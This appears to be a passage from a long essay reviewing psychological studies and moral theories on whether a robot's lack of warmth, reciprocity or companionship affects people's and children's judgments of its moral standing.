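Pointing out a robot's failings is another way to test whether they affect its standing. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) did this with 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an assistant controlled remotely. Nao played a guessing game about sports, told a story and danced, and it said the same things to every child.

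An adult interrupted each session 14 times. With half the children, she chatted about something unrelated to the robot, such as the creatures in fairy tales. With the other half, she explained what Nao couldn't do. She told them that it had no favourite colour and felt nothing, and that they couldn't really talk to it. She turned Nao around to show that it would keep talking with its back to the child. She ended by telling them that robots "can't really play together", because Nao didn't know that anyone was there.

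An adult told these children nearly every complaint a child could make about Nao's lack of reciprocity, and they believed her. Their average agreement that Nao could think for itself, choose what to do, and be happy or angry was 1.60 on a five-point scale, against 3.53 among the other children. Yet they felt about as close to Nao as the other children did (3.75 against 3.89, p = .241). The questions about closeness included whether Nao was a friend and whether the child and Nao were a good match.

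Children who heard the explanations did trust Nao less (3.89 against 4.33, p = .001). One of the trust questions was whether Nao could keep a secret, so the explanations seem to have hurt Nao's standing as a confidant more than as a friend. van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to television characters, imaginary companions and objects they are attached to. Children can love an object such as a stuffed rabbit without needing it to return their affection.

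The children's scores varied so widely that closeness could really have dropped by almost 0.4 points, nearly as much as trust did. In a later experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either explained its own limitations or didn't mention them. Those who heard the explanation felt less close to the robot and trusted it less, and both effects were partly explained by how humanlike the children thought it was.

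The larger sample may have picked up an effect that the first experiment was too small to detect. But who explained the robot's limitations could also matter. In the first experiment, van Straten and colleagues had an adult do it, because a robot that describes its own limitations seems self-aware. Even so, hearing that a robot feels nothing may put children off more when it comes from the robot, their new playmate, than from an adult. In the University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots future friends* (2021), van Straten says that children may see robots as potential friends regardless of what they know about the technology. The later experiment doesn't contradict this, since children can become less close to a robot without ruling it out as a friend.

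The questionnaire in the first experiment included no questions about whether it would be all right to hurt Nao or shut it away. The children who had heard the explanations still thought of Nao as something like a friend, but had largely stopped believing that it had feelings. If they had objected to mistreating it as often as the other children, that would have been good evidence that seeing a robot as a friend can be enough to make children think it shouldn't be mistreated.

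### Good robots, bad robots and runaway cars

Preschoolers may treat robots as members of a social group without giving them the same moral weight as humans. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* with two groups of children in Changsha, China, 74 in all and mostly five or six years old. The children first heard stories about humans and robots that behaved well or badly. In one group's stories, the badly behaved characters broke a social convention, for example by cutting in line. In the other group's stories, they did something worse, such as attacking someone or driving dangerously.

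The children then saw pictures of a vehicle heading towards one or more of these characters. They could press a switch to send it towards others instead, and they rated how appropriate this was from 1 to 7. In both groups, they rated saving well-behaved robots and well-behaved humans similarly. Their ratings also didn't differ significantly between humans and robots that had only broken a convention. But they thought it less appropriate to save a robot that had done serious harm than to save a human who had (p = .006). When the alternative victim had also done harm, for instance, the average ratings were 2.28 for robots and 2.78 for humans.

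Zeng and colleagues suggest that children give humans a basic level of moral consideration, which humans keep even if they behave badly. A robot seems to need to earn its protection by treating others well. This would be a broad form of reciprocity, because the robot's good behavior benefits others rather than the child.

However, every dilemma was between humans or between robots, so the children never had to choose between a human and a robot. A high rating for saving a good robot may therefore mean only that the children thought it deserved saving more than a bad one, and they might still have sacrificed it at once for a human. The evidence for a contrast between conventions and morality is also weak, because the difference between the two groups of children was not statistically significant (p = .082). The children saw the robots only in pictures, so the experiment can't show whether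 getting to know one would have made them more forgiving.

### When a companion robot's service ends

People who live with a robot sometimes have to decide what they owe it when its maker stops supporting it. Sony announced the end of AIBO in 2006 and stopped supporting it in 2014. Private businesses then began to offer "veterinary" care for the ageing robots, Judith Donath writes in an essay on Vivatropolis. Hiroshi Funabashi, a former Sony engineer who became one of these robot vets, thought "repair" was the wrong word for the work. Kamino and colleagues, cited in *It was Tragic* (2025), interviewed robot owners, sellers and repairers in 2024 and similarly concluded that repair involves more than getting a robot to work again.

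Owners who take a robot to a "vet" are treating it much like a pet, which suggests that they may grant it moral standing too. But they also want their companion back. People who pay to have an old dog treated usually do so for the dog's sake as well as their own, and we can't tell from a repair bill how much each motive mattered to AIBO's owners.

Jibo, a talking home robot, said goodbye to its owners when the company behind it shut down its online services. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) recounts that the robot thanked them "very, very much for having me around" and did a last dance. Many people who had no Jibo also reacted to its end on Twitter. *It was Tragic* describes a 2020 comparison of such reactions with tweets about the deaths of celebrities and cats. People often used similar language for robots and humans, and most addressed the robots as "you" or called them "he" or "she" instead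 of "it".

One of the robots in that comparison was Opportunity, a rover that spent its working life on Mars. It never kept these people company in the usual sense, so companionship can't be necessary for this kind of language. Mourning also doesn't imply that anyone has done wrong. People grieve for a friend who dies peacefully in their sleep, even though nobody has wronged that friend.

The destruction of the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT was different, because somebody was to blame. *It was Tragic* cites an analysis of public reactions in which people felt a strong emotional connection to hitchBOT and thought destroying it was morally wrong. These reactions fit the idea that companionship brings moral standing, but they would also fit anger on behalf of hitchBOT's makers and the many strangers who had given it a lift.

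The clearest recent case is Moxie, a $799 robot for children. Its maker, Embodied, ran into financial trouble, and the robot was due to go offline four years after its release, according to Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'*. Some owners mourned it as a friend, while others demanded refunds. Those who wanted refunds thought the company had wronged them, but may not have considered whether it had also wronged the robot.

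*I don't Want You to Die* (2025) describes videos in which some children went further, sobbing and begging for someone to "save" their friend. They were plainly upset about losing Moxie, and some may also have been afraid for Moxie. A child who begs not to lose a friend is usually worried about both the loss and the friend, and we can't separate the two worries from videos posted by parents.

The same paper reports a survey that asked 72 people in the United States who was responsible for a child's suffering after such a loss. Respondents thought the company, parents, developers and government shared responsibility. They were sharply divided over whether the service should continue. Supporters suggested technical fixes, funding or government help to keep it going, while opponents mentioned business realities and the risk that children would become unhealthily dependent.

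All of these duties are to the child. The survey asked about the child's suffering, so we can't tell from the answers whether anyone thought Moxie was owed something. Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), who also studied the Moxie shutdown, argue that companies put care into how people's bonds with a robot begin and give far less attention to how they end. This, too, is mainly a concern about the people who lose the robot. Nobody seems to have asked Moxie's owners whether switching it off would wrong Moxie itself.

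### Companions that can hold a conversation

Moxie used a large language model to hold open-ended conversations, which earlier companion robots could not do. This addressed at least part of the complaint that Robovie was poor at conversation.

Fluent conversation has also led people to treat programs without bodies as companions. *Deco* (2026) discusses chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI alongside physical robots such as LOVOT, which learns its owner's routines. Users of the chatbots can write a companion's backstory and talk to it for as long as they like. *Deco* also cites work which found that ComPeer, a program that starts conversations with its users, felt more like a genuine social partner because it did so. The complaint that a robot feels cold to the touch doesn't apply to a chatbot, and a program that contacts its users first does at least part of what people expect from a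 friend.

Machines now have more ways to be good company, but conversation hasn't become a requirement. Two decades ago, AIBO's owners called it a pal and one of the family, even though it couldn't chat with them. A robot that is stiff and cold to the touch might make up for it by being interesting to talk to, whereas Robovie's young critics found it lacking in both touch and conversation.

It is much less certain that talking companions will also gain moral standing. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that people's empathy for them may create pressure to grant them rights, whether or not their designers think this is warranted. It recommends that designers track how users see their companions' moral status. AIBO's owners are a reason for caution about the paper's prediction, because so few of them went from calling a robot family to claiming that it had rights.

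Unlike AIBO, however, a talking companion can tell people that it is afraid or wants to stay. The children in Seattle heard Robovie argue against being put in the closet, and more than half of them objected to it too. If a companion's words can move people in this way, its maker has some control over how protective they become. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* raises a similar worry about money, and imagines a robot that claims to love its owner and then asks them to buy it some brothers and sisters. An owner who has heard such a plea every evening for a year may sincerely believe that refusing would be cruel, and whoever wrote the robot's script would be responsible for much of that belief.

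## Is the missing warmth itself the reason, or the missing feelings it suggests?

Suppose someone hugs a robot, finds it cold and stiff, and later says it is fine to shut it in a closet. The direct view is that the robot's lack of warmth, reciprocity or companionship leads to this judgment by itself. The feelings view is that this lack matters only because the person takes it as a sign that the robot can't feel.

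On the excuse view, people first decide that the robot doesn't matter, perhaps because it is a machine or because mistreating it is convenient, and then describe it as cold or mindless to justify the decision.

These views make different predictions. If two robots seem equally able to feel but one is friendlier, people should protect the friendlier one more if the direct view is right, and both equally if the feelings view is right. If the excuse view is right, people who have mistreated a robot should describe it as colder or less able to feel than people who haven't, even when the robot is the same. More than one view could be right, since someone can care about a robot's feelings and also treat a robot better because it has been kind to them.

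### Feelings and protection from harm

The best-known evidence for the feelings view comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which analysed 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey on mental capacities, respondents compared pairs of characters on a single capacity, such as hunger or self-control. The answers for 18 capacities mostly reduced to two dimensions, experience and agency. Respondents were most reluctant to harm the characters that seemed high in experience. They credited Kismet with moderate agency, but only about as much experience as the dead woman.

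People were told that Kismet picks up people's social signals and answers with its own, through its gaze, face and voice, but they still thought it felt almost nothing. This is a little surprising if people take reciprocity as a sign of feelings. But there was no unresponsive robot for comparison, and people might have rated such a robot even lower.

Gray and colleagues asked people which character would be "more painful for you to harm". This measures the respondent's own distress, which is not quite the same as moral standing. Most of us would find it more painful to hurt our own dog than a stranger's, but we would wrong either dog by hurting it. They also asked which character people liked more, which bears on the direct view, but 13 characters are too few to tell whether liking or perceived feelings better explains the reluctance to harm.

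*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) examined how these judgments change with age. In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy who pushed Drew to the ground and called Drew a mean name. Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the child's group. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot), the children rated how much this hurt Drew and how much Drew could feel things like fear and happiness. In a second experiment, 156 adults answered the same questions.

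The children rated the robot 1.75 for experience, between the boy (2.50) and the bear (1.25). The adults rated it only 0.34, hardly more than the bear (0.29). The children also thought the robot was hurt nearly as much as the boy (2.40 against 2.78), whereas the adults thought it was hurt much less than the boy (0.76 against 2.27).

Adults who credited Drew with more capacity to feel also thought that Drew was hurt more. This is nearly true by definition, because a mean name can't hurt someone who can't feel. The adults' views on punishment are more informative. They rated the robot's capacity to feel 2.29 points below the boy's, but wanted only 0.37 points less punishment for the robot's attacker than for the boy's. They must have been thinking about more than the victim's feelings. Perhaps they minded the damage to somebody's property, or disliked the attacker for bullying.

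Next, Reinecke and colleagues asked 148 children aged 5 to 10 whether it was okay or not okay to treat Drew this way. Older children distinguished more sharply between the robot and the boy, both in what each could feel and in how acceptable it was to mistreat them. Perceived experience predicted the moral judgments better than perceived agency did (coefficients of 0.24 and 0.13). But each child judged the boy, the robot and the bear, which differ in many ways besides their feelings.

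In the last experiment, 151 children decided how many of four tokens to keep towards a prize and how many to give to a boy, a robot, a bear or a rock. This time the researchers adjusted for which recipient the child was considering, and experience predicted giving only slightly better than agency did (0.12 against 0.11). Giving tokens is also an odd measure of moral standing, since some children gave tokens to the rock, perhaps because an experimenter was watching.

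In the three experiments with children (415 participants in total) and the one with adults, people who denied that robots have feelings also tended to deny them moral standing, which fits the feelings view. But nobody asked the participants whether Drew was nice or would make a good friend. If older children also find robots less appealing as friends, the direct view could explain the same decline.

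### Which robots children would befriend

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, did ask about friendship. They showed 96 children aged 6 to 9 pictures of four Nao robots that differed only in colour. The experimenter told each child which capacities each robot had and lacked, then checked that the child had understood. The children rated how much they wanted to be friends with each robot and how nice it was, again from 0 to 3.

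| What the robot could do | Wish to be friends | Niceness |
|---|---|---|
| None of the things a child can do | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| Think, remember, choose and talk | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Feel happy, sad and love | 1.98 | 2.45 |
| Feel hunger, pain, tiredness and sickness | 1.75 | 2.02 |

The children thought the loving robot was the nicest, but they were no keener to befriend it than the thinking robot (p = .621), which the experimenter had said couldn't feel anything in its heart or body. So interpersonal warmth and the capacity to return affection did not seem to make a robot more appealing as a friend. This fits the earlier finding that Dutch children stayed close to Nao after an adult told them that it felt nothing.

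The robot that could feel pain was a slightly less popular friend than the thinking robot (p = .012) or the loving one (p = .036). This suggests that children want different qualities in a friend than people usually look for in a moral patient. We can't be sure the children would have protected the robot that felt pain, because the researchers did not ask whether it would be wrong to hurt any of the robots.

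Older children were less willing to befriend the robots in general (p = .003). This gives some support to the worry about Reinecke and colleagues' results, because it suggests that robots' social standing may decline at about the same age as their moral standing. However, an earlier version of the study with 95 children found no such decline in willingness to befriend the robots. Its descriptions didn't say what the robots couldn't do, so the children may have assumed the robots had abilities the experimenter hadn't mentioned.

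### Eleven features compared

To find out which features matter most, researchers have to vary several at once. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) did this in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* with 1,163 people in the United States. Each person saw 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings, making 30,238 descriptions across the study, and chose which being in each pair would be more morally wrong to harm. The study covered eleven features, but each person saw only seven, which stayed the same in every pair while their levels changed at random.

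One pair looked like this:

| Feature | Being 1 | Being 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human control | To a great extent | To a great extent |
| Uses intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Acts on moral judgments | Not at all | Somewhat |
| Cooperates with humans | To a great extent | Somewhat |
| Runs a complex program | Somewhat | Not at all |
| Purpose | Subject of experiments | Social companionship |
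| Body | Robot-like | Human-like |

Researchers can learn little from a single choice between these two beings, because the beings differ in five ways. But the levels are random, so the other differences average out over thousands of choices. Researchers can then estimate how much more often people choose a being that cooperates to a great extent than one that doesn't cooperate at all.

On average, the second being's moral judgment adds about 11 percentage points, its purpose 8 and its body 9. The first being gains about 8 for cooperation and 5 or 6 for complexity. If these effects add up, we can roughly predict that most people will think it is worse to harm the second being, even though it is less cooperative.

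These were the main effects, comparing the highest level of each feature with the lowest:

| Feature | Effect (percentage points) | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | 23.7 | Interpersonal warmth, in part |
| Emotion expression | 22.1 | Interpersonal warmth, or a sign of feelings |
| Emotion recognition | 18.4 | Interpersonal warmth, or reciprocity in affection |
| Cooperation | 17.6 | Reciprocity |
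| Human-like body | 15.9 | None of these |
| Damage avoidance | 12.2 | A sign of feelings |

Cooperation is the feature most like reciprocity. One of Robovie's critics wanted someone who could sense how the child felt and respond, which is close to emotion recognition. A being that acts on moral judgments is presumably well-disposed towards others, though it might be fair without being affectionate. Being intended for companionship had a smaller effect. People were 8 to 12 points less likely to choose a being that existed for business, entertainment or experiments than one for social companionship.

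At face value, this is some of the best evidence for the direct view. A being that tries to avoid damage gives people reason to think that it can feel pain but not that it is kind, and the reverse is true of a cooperative being. Cooperation had a significantly larger effect than damage avoidance.

Damage avoidance is a weak sign of pain, though, since a robot vacuum cleaner can avoid falling down stairs. Emotion expression suggests feelings much more strongly, and it was one of the two most important features. Someone who picks the being that expresses more emotion might care about its feelings, or might just find it warmer.

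Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see artificial beings as threatening and grant them moral consideration only if they seem to have good intentions. This resembles the idea that Chinese preschoolers expect robots to earn protection by behaving well. Ladak and colleagues did not measure how threatening each being seemed, so their explanation is a guess. Participants may also have been thinking of the humans who would lose a cooperative helper. In a follow-up with 20 new participants, however, most of the reasons people gave concerned the beings themselves, and almost half said they chose beings that seemed more human.

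*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) goes further and takes the experiment as a sign that people judge an AI's moral status by relational and behavioural cues rather than by verified consciousness. But Ladak and colleagues deliberately left feelings out of the descriptions, because some people think that machines can't have them. The participants had no information about consciousness, so their choices can't show that they would ignore it if it were verified.

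The researchers asked participants whether artificial beings could ever experience pain or pleasure, but did not use the answers in their main analysis. It would be worth checking whether cooperation mattered as much to participants who said no. If it did, they could hardly have been treating cooperation as a sign of feelings.

The experiment also made people pick one being from every pair. Even someone who thinks that nobody can wrong a machine had to choose, perhaps picking the one they would feel worse about breaking. So the effects show which features people favour, but not how many people grant any of these beings moral standing.

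### Companion products, cars and ants

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) surveyed 975 people in the United States about real products. Each person saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities from a list of 26, which included 14 AI systems. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each entity could feel pain and pleasure, how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserved. The researchers averaged the last two ratings to measure moral patiency.

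Jennie, a robotic companion puppy that responds to touch and sound, scored highest among the AI systems on both experience (16.87) and moral patiency (35.92). Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, scored lowest on both (4.86 and 18.41). Jennie also scored lowest on agency, so people could feel protective of it without thinking it was clever. But they may have responded to its puppy-like face rather than its purpose as a companion.

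Companion chatbots did less well. People thought Replika, a chatbot built for companionship, felt a little more than ChatGPT, but rated the two about the same on moral patiency. Wysa, a chatbot that offers emotional support, scored no higher. Tesla's self-driving car and Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, scored higher on moral patiency than all three chatbots, though people thought Replika felt more than the car or Spot.

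Neither companionship nor perceived feelings can explain why people thought it worse to harm a car than to harm a companion chatbot. A car costs a lot and may have people in it, and it is easier to imagine harming something that has a body. People can object to damaging a car for these reasons without thinking that a car can be a victim.

Across the AI systems, perceived experience predicted moral patiency more than twice as strongly as perceived agency did. The comparison with animals also supports the feelings view. An ant offers no warmth, reciprocity or companionship, but people attributed more experience and moral patiency to it than to any of the AI systems, including Jennie. But people may care that an ant is alive, regardless of what it can feel.

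*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025), a survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults, casts some doubt on whether feelings are enough for moral standing. Even when told to suppose that an AI system had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel, both groups were largely divided on whether its welfare deserves protection for its own sake. They were also much less supportive of protecting such systems than of protecting animals. Some of those who didn't support protection may have been unable to imagine a machine that feels. The rest must want something more than feelings, such as life, a human-like nature or some kind of relationship.

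### When people see a robot come to harm

In the best-known experiments on this, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013, *The Harm-Made Mind*) found that people attributed more mind to a patient in a vegetative state, a corpse or a robot after learning that someone had intentionally harmed it. The excuse view predicts the opposite, that people will see less in a robot once someone has mistreated it. The usual explanation for the finding is that we think of a wrong as having a wrongdoer and a victim, so when an act looks cruel, we look for someone who suffers from it. The finding mirrors the result in which people who imagined repairing a housework robot thought it more capable of pleasure.

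In Ward and colleagues' fifth experiment, by contrast, people attributed less mind to clearly conscious victims after someone had harmed them. This is closer to the excuse view and resembles how some meat-eaters deny that farm animals have minds. So the excuse view might apply to robots only once people think of them as conscious.

In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), Wieringa, Müller and colleagues repeated the robot experiment with 429 people and then with 677. Participants read about George, a complex social robot, and Dr. Richardson, who either oiled George's circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. George could detect and show emotions in only half of the stories.

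People who read about the stabbing rated George as somewhat more capable of feeling pain. In the larger experiment, the average rating rose from 2.14 to 2.73 out of 7 for the emotional George and from 1.34 to 1.57 for the unemotional one. Most people still disagreed that it could feel pain. Ratings of George's mind as a whole did not change significantly in either experiment.

The researchers explain this by two opposing effects. In the larger experiment, they estimate that the stabbing raised ratings of George's mind by 0.20 points through perceived pain and lowered them by 0.21 points directly. They suggest that people may have denied George a mind to justify the harm, which would be evidence for the excuse view.

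But the calculation could produce the same result even if nobody was making excuses. Some people credit robots with more of every feeling, including pain, joy and pride. Suppose reading about the stabbing raises everyone's pain rating slightly and leaves their other ratings unchanged. Someone who rated George's pain at 3 after reading about the stabbing would otherwise have rated it lower, and probably gives low ratings for joy and pride too. Compared with someone who gave a 3 after reading about the oiling, they will seem to be denying George a mind. The same doubt may apply to a similar pattern in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, where seeing a robot in a harmful situation made people like it more through empathy but otherwise made them like it less.

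Two other papers offer some evidence but don't settle the question. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) again found that people saw more mind in artificial victims of harm. In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), the robots did the harming, and people saw less mind in them. People can therefore disapprove of a robot and also have a low opinion of its mind. But these robots had behaved badly, so people who called them cold would have been describing their behaviour rather than inventing an excuse.

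These experiments don't test the excuse view well, because the participants only read about or watched somebody else's behaviour and so had nothing to excuse. They also rated the victims' minds, not their warmth, so we can't tell whether people call a robot cold after deciding that it doesn't matter.

Wieringa and colleagues' results are more useful for testing the feelings view. People thought that the emotional George was more capable of pain, but in both experiments they judged Dr. Richardson's actions only slightly more harshly when he stabbed the emotional George, and the difference was not significant (p = .079 and p = .082). Any effect of George's emotions on the verdict was evidently small.

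Ownership can't fully explain why people condemned the stabbing. In the second experiment, Dr. Richardson had built George himself, and people still rated the stabbing at 2.72 on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). Participants also thought he was less kind and helpful in general if he had stabbed the robot. They may have been condemning his cruelty without thinking it had a victim.

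### Reasons people gave after watching abuse

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, asked 201 people to explain their reactions to robot abuse. Each person watched one of three videos, about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot. In the other two, people laughed as they kicked and pushed a two-legged robot or a humanoid one.

People were over a point angrier when someone abused the two-legged and humanoid robots than when someone abused the spider. They were also more open to a relationship with those robots, as measured with statements such as "I would accept the robot as a buddy". Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's human-likeness determines whether people extend moral consideration to it.

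However, the videos differed in the kind of abuse as well as the kind of robot. Some viewers took tearing off a machine's legs one by one as an engineering test, whereas laughing while kicking something looks like bullying. The people who watched the kicking might have been just as angry if the robot had looked like a spider.

People who saw nothing wrong with the abuse said the robot was a machine, wasn't alive or had no feelings. One said that a robot "does not feel pain that an animal does". None of the people Yang and colleagues quote excused the abuse because the robot was cold, gave nothing back or would make a poor friend. This matches the Robovie interviews, in which children who thought some mistreatment was acceptable mostly based this on what the robot was or could feel.

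We shouldn't make too much of this silence. The participants had never touched or talked to the robots, so they had no chance to find them cold. The researchers also asked participants how they would react if the victim were an animal, which invites answers about life and pain. People also may not know why a spider-like robot leaves them unmoved. One viewer of the video of that robot called the treatment acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it", and couldn't explain why.

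Many who objected to the kicking also said the robot had no feelings. They criticised the people doing it, and some worried that anyone who bullies a machine might bully a child. People seemed to have the same kind of concern about Dr. Richardson. This concern can explain why someone condemns the abuse of a robot they think can't feel, without implying that the robot has any standing of its own.

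One participant thought that robots should have protections if we start "bringing robots in our homes as family members". Others said that protection would depend on robots becoming sentient or acquiring artificial emotions. So at least one person was willing to base future protection on companionship, as the direct view predicts, though being part of a family may also have suggested to them that the robot would have feelings.

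### An experiment to separate the three views

Researchers could separate these explanations by independently varying how warmly a robot behaves and what participants are told about its feelings. They could tell half the participants that the robot can feel pain and fear, and the other half that it can't. Within each half, some people would meet a friendly robot that hugs back and acts interested in them, while others would meet the same robot behaving curtly and keeping its arms at its sides. An experimenter would then shut the robot in a closet and ask everyone whether that was all right, and why.

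If the direct view is right, people should object more on behalf of the friendly robot than the curt one, even when they believe it feels nothing. If only feelings matter, they should object equally on behalf of friendly and curt robots that can feel, and hardly at all for those that can't. If both warmth and feelings matter, the experiment would give an idea of which matters more.

To test the excuse view, researchers would also need to have some participants shut the robot in the closet themselves and then rate how warm it was and what it could feel, while others rated it without having done anything to it. Lower ratings from those who had shut it away would suggest that they were justifying what they had done. The researchers would have to assign participants to the two groups at random, because people who already find the robot cold may be readier to put it in the closet.

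The hardest part would be getting participants to believe what they are told about the robot's feelings. A robot that hugs back and asks about someone's day may seem to feel something whatever the experimenter says. So the researchers would have to ask participants what they think the robot can feel, and check that the friendly and curt versions score about the same. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used an extreme description of this kind, asking people to imagine a robot physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. It measured how much they thought the robot would understand being harmed and how wrong they thought it would be to harm it.

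*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) comes closer to the full design. Its experiments varied how much of a mind a robot was described as having and how socially it behaved, and they also measured moral concern. The descriptions and behaviour affected how much mind people saw in the robot in virtual settings but not in the real world. People's answers about an imagined robot may therefore not carry over to a real one, which is a reason to run the new experiment with a robot they can hug.

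A simpler test would add only one question. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi already have descriptions of two robots, one that thinks but feels nothing and one that feels pain but can't think or love. Children would rather befriend the one that thinks. The researchers could also ask them which robot it would be worse to push over. If children chose the one that feels pain, they would be more protective of the robot they liked less as a friend.

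## Would a lack of reciprocity or friendship justify denying a robot moral standing?

Children may choose to protect one robot over another, but they could be wrong about which one deserves it. Moral philosophers ask what ought to matter, and some tie moral standing to reciprocity or friendship. Their theories are the natural place to look for a good argument that a robot can't be wronged because it is a poor companion.

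The reasoning would go like this:

1. We can wrong a being only if it can take part in reciprocal relationships.
2. Robots can't take part in reciprocal relationships.
3. So we can't wrong robots.

The conclusion follows only if "reciprocal" means the same thing throughout the argument. If it means responding in kind, the claim that robots lack reciprocity is false, since Moffuly hugs people back and Robovie takes turns at I Spy. If it means caring about someone who cares about you, robots may well lack it, but so do newborn babies. Defending the argument requires a kind of reciprocity that babies have and robots lack.

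People's complaints about robots are also too weak to support the argument. A child who hugs Robovie and feels nothing has learned that one robot gave nothing back on one occasion, which doesn't show that no robot could.

### Morality as a bargain

Contract theories give the most direct support to the idea that we owe nothing to beings that can't reciprocate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, these theories try to derive all of morality from a hypothetical agreement among rational agents, who accept duties to others in return for the same protection. A being that can make and keep such an agreement clearly has moral standing, but it is much harder to determine whether other beings do.

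In David Gauthier's version, from *Morals by Agreement* (1986), people accept limits on how they treat others because they gain when others accept the same limits. This would make sense of the Americans who kept an AI's points without much guilt, since the AI had no use for anything they could give it. But a baby with a fatal illness will never have anything to trade either. We might agree to protect people with severe dementia in case we develop it ourselves, but that reason doesn't extend to deer or people born with severe cognitive disabilities, because we know we will never be in their position. Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with severe impairments fall outside a morality of this kind, but most of us would reject the theory before accepting that.

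Some contract theorists reply that people could reasonably refuse any agreement that leaves out their children or others they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes a dispute over whether this protects those beings for their own sake or only for the sake of the people who love them. The reply also covers too much, because a parent whose child adores a Moxie could refuse to sign unless the agreement protected Moxie. It covers too little as well, because no one would hold out for an orphan whom nobody loves.

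T. M. Scanlon's version, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), replaces mutual advantage with mutual justification. Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon considers letting a trustee object on behalf of a creature that can't argue for itself. A trustee could speak for a baby, a person with dementia or a deer, and could object that setting a cat on fire would hurt the cat.

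This handles the hard cases much better, but it no longer relies on reciprocity. The trustee only needs to know what is good or bad for the creature. A trustee for Robovie would have to work out whether an hour in the closet is bad for Robovie, which doesn't depend on whether Robovie is good at hugging.

Elizabeth Anderson requires less than a contract. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, a being can have rights only if it can adjust to moral agents who adjust to it in turn. A rat can't do this with most people, but it might with a rat lover, and so it might acquire rights against that person alone. Because this is a condition only for having rights, someone who accepts it can still think that torturing a rat wrongs the rat. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers around our feet is easier to live with than a rat, so the condition doesn't exclude robots either.

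### Care and the response it needs

The care ethicist Nel Noddings comes closer to what bothered the children about Robovie's hug. In *Caring* (1984), she argues that a caring relation is complete only when the one who receives the care responds to it. The response can be as simple as a baby's smile or wriggle of pleasure, and need not be care in return. In her view, how strongly we must care for someone depends partly on whether such a relation exists or could develop.

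Reciprocity matters to carers, who rely on responses to tell whether they are helping and find it exhausting to care for someone who never responds. But a person in the last stage of dementia may no longer react to a voice or a touch, and it would be perverse if our duties to them faded as they became more helpless. Wild animals are also difficult for Noddings's theory. She felt obliged to her cat but wrote that she had no relation with rats and was unlikely ever to have one.

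She also said that she would not torture a rat. A defender can therefore reply that the response completes a relationship of care but was not meant to determine whom we may hurt. This reply is sensible, but it gives up the claim that we can wrong only those who can reciprocate. If we owe a rat freedom from torture even though it will never respond to us, we might also owe something to an unresponsive robot, provided the robot could suffer.

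Noddings's account may still explain why a returned squeeze from a robot leaves some people unmoved. In her view, the cared-for has to receive the care as well as react to it. HuggieBot's sensors register a squeeze and its arms tighten, but it's far from clear that the robot has received anything. People who complained that the PR2 didn't understand why they wanted a hug may have had a similar thought.

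### Being a friend and being befriended

A baby can't be anyone's friend in the full sense, but people can love it and share their lives with it. Thaddeus Metz bases a theory of moral status on this difference, drawing on sub-Saharan African ideas about community. In *An African Theory of Moral Status* (2011), he says a good theory should explain why a newborn has a higher status than a late foetus, and why a severely incapacitated human has a higher status than an animal with the same mental capacities. He proposes that a being's status rises with its capacity to be part of a communal relationship with us. In *Defending a Relational Account of Moral Status* (2024), he explains that a being can be part of one either as a subject, by communing with us, or as an object with which we commune.

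Metz's theory handles the cases that trouble contract theories. We can include a person with severe dementia in our lives even if they no longer know who we are, and we can sympathise with a deer and help it even if it always runs away. Metz bases moral status on what a being is capable of, so a neglected child has the same status as a cherished one, and a robot would not lose status just because its owner found it dull.

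One objection to Metz's theory is that human sympathy seems to be the wrong measure of moral standing. Most people can more easily commune with a puppy than with a bat, but a broken leg may hurt the bat just as much. Metz could answer that people can learn to care about bats, and that his theory concerns what people are able to do, not what they find easy. But if we met creatures so strange that no human could ever care about them, it would still be odd to conclude that their agony mattered less.

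Whether a robot could qualify depends on what communing involves. For Metz, it includes acting for the other's good. Coates, in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, reports Metz's view that only sentient beings can have moral status, but argues that this is a mistake and that Metz's theory applies more widely than Metz thinks. Coates is writing about the environment, and it is fairly easy to say what is good for a tree. With a robot, we would first have to show that charging its battery or oiling its joints is good for the robot, not merely for its user.

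Nancy Jecker and her co-authors apply African ideas directly to robots in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots, Untapped Insights from Africa*. One of their cases is Adam, an android in Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*, who reports a crime that his owner had conspired to hide. They argue that Adam would count as a person on Kantian and utilitarian views but not in the African sense. This is about as close as philosophers come to rating a robot lower because of how it relates to others. But in much African philosophy, people achieve personhood by living well with others, and someone who falls short can still be wronged. Adam could therefore fail to be a person in this sense and still be wronged if his owner smashed him.

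### Is friendly behaviour enough?

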